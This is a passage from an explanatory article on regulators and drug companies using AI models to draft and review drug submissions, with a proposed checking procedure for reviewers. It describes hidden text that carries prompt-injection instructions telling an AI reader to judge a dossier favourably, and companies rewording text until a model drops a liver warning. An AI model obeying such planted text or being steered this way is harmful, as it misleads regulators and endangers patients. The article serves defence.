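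Officials have acknowledged two weaknesses. According to Turow, Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said that AI doesn't interpret the quality of scientific evidence. It may report that 100 papers consider a substance dangerous and three don't, without assessing whether the three were the better studies. The second weakness is that the answers can change from one query to the next.

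### A reader that resembles the writer

If the drug maker drafts its summary with one language model and the regulator condenses it with a similar one, the second model may accept the first one's errors. Kim and colleagues found this in models grading multiple-choice answers, so the size of the effect in a dossier is unknown. It should be small when the second model only has to compare two numbers, and is probably larger when it has to judge whether "mild" fairly describes the liver findings, because a model that would have chosen the same word is less likely to flag it.

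A drug company and its regulator are quite likely to use the same AI supplier. BioSpace reports that many of the largest drug companies work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other major AI suppliers, and a regulator has only a few such suppliers to choose from. The regulator may not know about the overlap, because companies apparently don't have to declare that AI drafted a summary or which model they used.

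The regulator could measure the effect with old submissions. Suppose it takes 50 human-written summaries and has a model rewrite each one, while a person confirms that every number and finding is unchanged. The AI reader then examines both versions. If it raises 200 objections to the originals and only 150 to the rewritten ones, a quarter of the objections have disappeared because of the wording. The test should use several models for the rewriting, including the reader's own, to separate a general preference for AI-written text from a preference for familiar text. It should also count how many objections were justified, because the rewritten versions may simply be clearer.

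### How writers adapt to a machine reader

Companies have already begun preparing their submissions for AI readers. Turow says manufacturers are building tools to analyse their documents before filing, and officials told them to expect the FDA to apply AI to what they submit. Hogan Lovells recommends consistent terms, better cross-references and conclusions that clearly trace back to the tables. Brandon Rice of Weave, the company behind Takeda's drafting tool, advises removing ambiguous language because it can lead a model to a wrong output (Tsang, in *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA’s new AI tool*). These changes would also help human reviewers.

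Some adaptations add work. Tsang quotes Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which runs animal studies for drug companies, as saying that clients were starting to receive questions about background findings, which are changes that occur normally in laboratory animals and are unrelated to the drug. He wondered whether Elsa might be flagging findings that a person would have accepted. Nobody has established that link, and the questions could just as well come from a new reviewer or a change of policy. If he is right, study directors will start explaining every background finding in advance, which will make reports longer and make it harder for a person to spot a finding that the drug caused.

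A company can also adapt in ways that mislead the reader. Suppose it tests different wordings of the liver paragraph on a commercial model, and each has a 10% chance of producing a summary without the liver warning. If it tries 20 wordings, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one loses the warning is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Every sentence in that version could be true. The company might not intend to hide anything, if its writers just keep editing until the model stops raising concerns. The edits would work on the regulator's model only to the extent that it behaves like the company's, which is another reason for the regulator to keep its exact prompts secret, or at least to vary them.

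Hidden text is a cruder method. A document can contain words that software extracts but a person looking at the page doesn't see, and these may include instructions for an AI reader to judge the document favourably, a form of prompt injection. The regulator can guard against this by taking its text from an image of the visible page and comparing it with the text stored in the file. A person should review any unexplained difference. A drug maker that hid text deliberately would take a great risk, because an official has to certify the submission, but the text could also come from a contractor's document that nobody at the company examined closely.

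The regulator can avoid much of this by working from data instead of prose, since a table of ALT readings can't be softened by careful wording. In a pilot that The Decoder describes, AstraZeneca and Amgen send the FDA data directly from trials that are still running. But the data arrive before the trial team has locked the database, so they will include readings that someone later corrects. If the laboratory has sent 126 instead of 96, the regulator may see the wrong value before the laboratory finds its mistake.

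### A procedure for the reviewer

The kinds of error in a dossier determine what a reviewer can add to the AI reader's work. In an invented example, 20 of the dossier's 1,000 figures are wrong when it arrives. Twelve contradict another part of the dossier, such as a 2 in the summary where the table has a 12. The other eight are wrong in the same way everywhere they appear, so a model can't find them by comparing the documents. The regulator's AI reader, which is related to the drug maker's model, finds six of the twelve contradictions.

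| Check | Wrong figures it finds | Wrong figures left | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reader related to the author's model | 6 | 14 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Rerun 30 key counts from the data | 3 | 11 | 5 hours |
| Second AI reader, unrelated to the author's model | 4 | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Read 150 random figures without the AI summary | about 1 | about 6 | 2.5 hours |

The times for the AI readers count only the time spent examining their flags, at five minutes per flag. If each model wrongly flags about 1% of the correct figures, or about ten, the first model produces 16 flags and the second adds 14 new ones.

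**The reviewer can use the patients' individual results to recount the figures that could change her decision.** She should have someone write a new program from the analysis plan, because the drug maker's program would again leave out patient 0171 and return 12 raised liver results instead of 13. Elsa can write the code, but a person should check the definition it uses, since another model may misunderstand the plan in the same way. The other five errors of this kind remain, either because nobody reran those counts or because the mistake is already in the data. If the laboratory misread 96 as 126, every recount will include that patient, and only the instrument's report can show the error.

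**The regulator should use a model unrelated to the drug maker's.** In the example, the second reader finds four of the six contradictions that the first reader missed. Another version of the first reader's model might find only one. Four is probably optimistic, because models from different suppliers still make some of the same mistakes. The regulator can measure this overlap by planting errors in copies of old dossiers and counting what each pair of models misses. It also needs to know which model the drug maker used, and could ask on the application form.

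**Read a random sample before opening the AI summary.** With seven wrong figures left, a sample of 150 will contain one of them on average, and at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.85^7 = 68%

So the sample does little to clean up the dossier, but it is more useful for detecting omissions. Suppose the reviewer reads several randomly chosen sections, lists 30 findings she considers important, and then looks for them in the AI summary. If the model drops one important finding in ten, she has about a 96% chance of noticing at least one gap. She has to make her list before she reads the summary, since people tend to rely too much on AI output once they have seen it. If the missing finding is the liver warning, she knows she can't use the summary as her guide to the safety section.

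The reviewer should record the exact question she asked the AI, the model version, the files it had access to, and every answer, not only the one she kept. "Summarise the safety findings" and "list every patient whose ALT rose above 120 within 30 days of the last dose" will produce very different results from the same dossier. Because answers to the same question can vary, she should also record how many times she asked. If a finding appears in seven out of ten summaries, a single summary has a 30% chance of leaving it out.

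The record is useful when someone discovers a fault later. Suppose the regulator reviewed 200 dossiers in a year and then learns that one version of a prompt tends to omit liver findings. If its records show that reviewers used this version on 40 dossiers, it can recheck only those, which would take 80 hours at two hours each. Without records, it would have to recheck all 200, which would take 400 hours.

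**The drug maker should be able to contest what the AI found.** The two models have raised 30 flags, ten right and 20 false alarms. Suppose the reviewer recognises 12 of the false alarms and sends the other 18 flags to the drug maker as questions. Eight of those are mistaken. One was raised because the summary gives 12 patients with raised liver enzymes while the table gives 15. The drug maker can reply that the table counts episodes, not patients, and point to the field that says so. Without a right of reply, these eight mistakes might stay in the review.

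The drug maker needs to know that the question came from software, and should receive the passages the question is based on. The regulator may not do this by default. FDA officials have said that the agency doesn't use AI for external communications, but according to Turow they acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about promotional material. A person at the regulator should also decide each disputed point. If another AI system judges the reply, a company could win by sending several pages of confident text that the system rates as convincing.

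The procedure takes about ten hours of the reviewer's time, plus time for correspondence. Comparing every figure with its table by hand would take almost 17 hours and would still miss the eight errors repeated in all the documents. In a real dossier with perhaps 100,000 figures, a full comparison would take about 1,700 hours. Checking a sample of 150 would still take two and a half hours, but the sample would give only some indication of the error rate and would hardly help the reviewer locate the errors.

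The FDA may already be doing some of this. Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance* (2026), an AI-written summary of a public meeting, describes a cancer pilot in which experienced users test prompts against past reviews and staff use the AI's output alongside their ordinary review. If the summary is accurate, the FDA could compare each AI review with the human one and publish the missing accuracy figures.

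### The case for AI readers, and the case against

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Every company's dossier gets the same questions, whichever reviewer is on duty | Answers vary between queries, and a blind spot affects every dossier |
| Coverage | Software can process every page, which no reviewer can | Processing a page doesn't mean that the model will report what matters on it |
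| Speed | Reviewers get information in minutes and patients may get medicines sooner | Checking takes time, and people may skip it to keep the gain |

The best argument for AI readers is that people can read so little themselves. Turow reports officials' estimate that FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions. The agency is also short of staff and, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, still recovering from the mass departures of 2025. A reviewer who has no time to read a module is probably better off with an AI summary than with nothing, as long as she knows that the summary may be incomplete.

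Software's clearest advantage is coverage. No person will compare every place in which a dossier mentions liver enzymes, so a model that finds even half of the contradictions is an improvement. A false alarm in this task wastes only five minutes, so the regulator can tolerate a fairly mediocre model.

Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI reviewers than it sounds, because a consistent tool also repeats its errors. Suppose 50 human reviewers each read one dossier containing a certain kind of liver warning, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking it. They will miss the warning in about ten dossiers, and no company can predict which. If the regulator instead uses one tool that always misses the warning when it appears in a footnote, the tool will miss it in every such dossier, and companies may eventually learn to put unfavourable findings in footnotes. A regulator could reduce this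 risk by using more than one model and by having people read a randomly chosen part of each dossier, without telling the company which part.

How quickly the regulator decides depends on how it uses the time Elsa saves. If a reviewer used to spend 20 hours of her 40-hour week gathering information and Elsa reduces that to five, she has 15 more hours, enough for the ten-hour procedure. If her manager fills that time with a second dossier, the agency will approve or reject medicines faster, but she will have no time to find out what the summary omitted.
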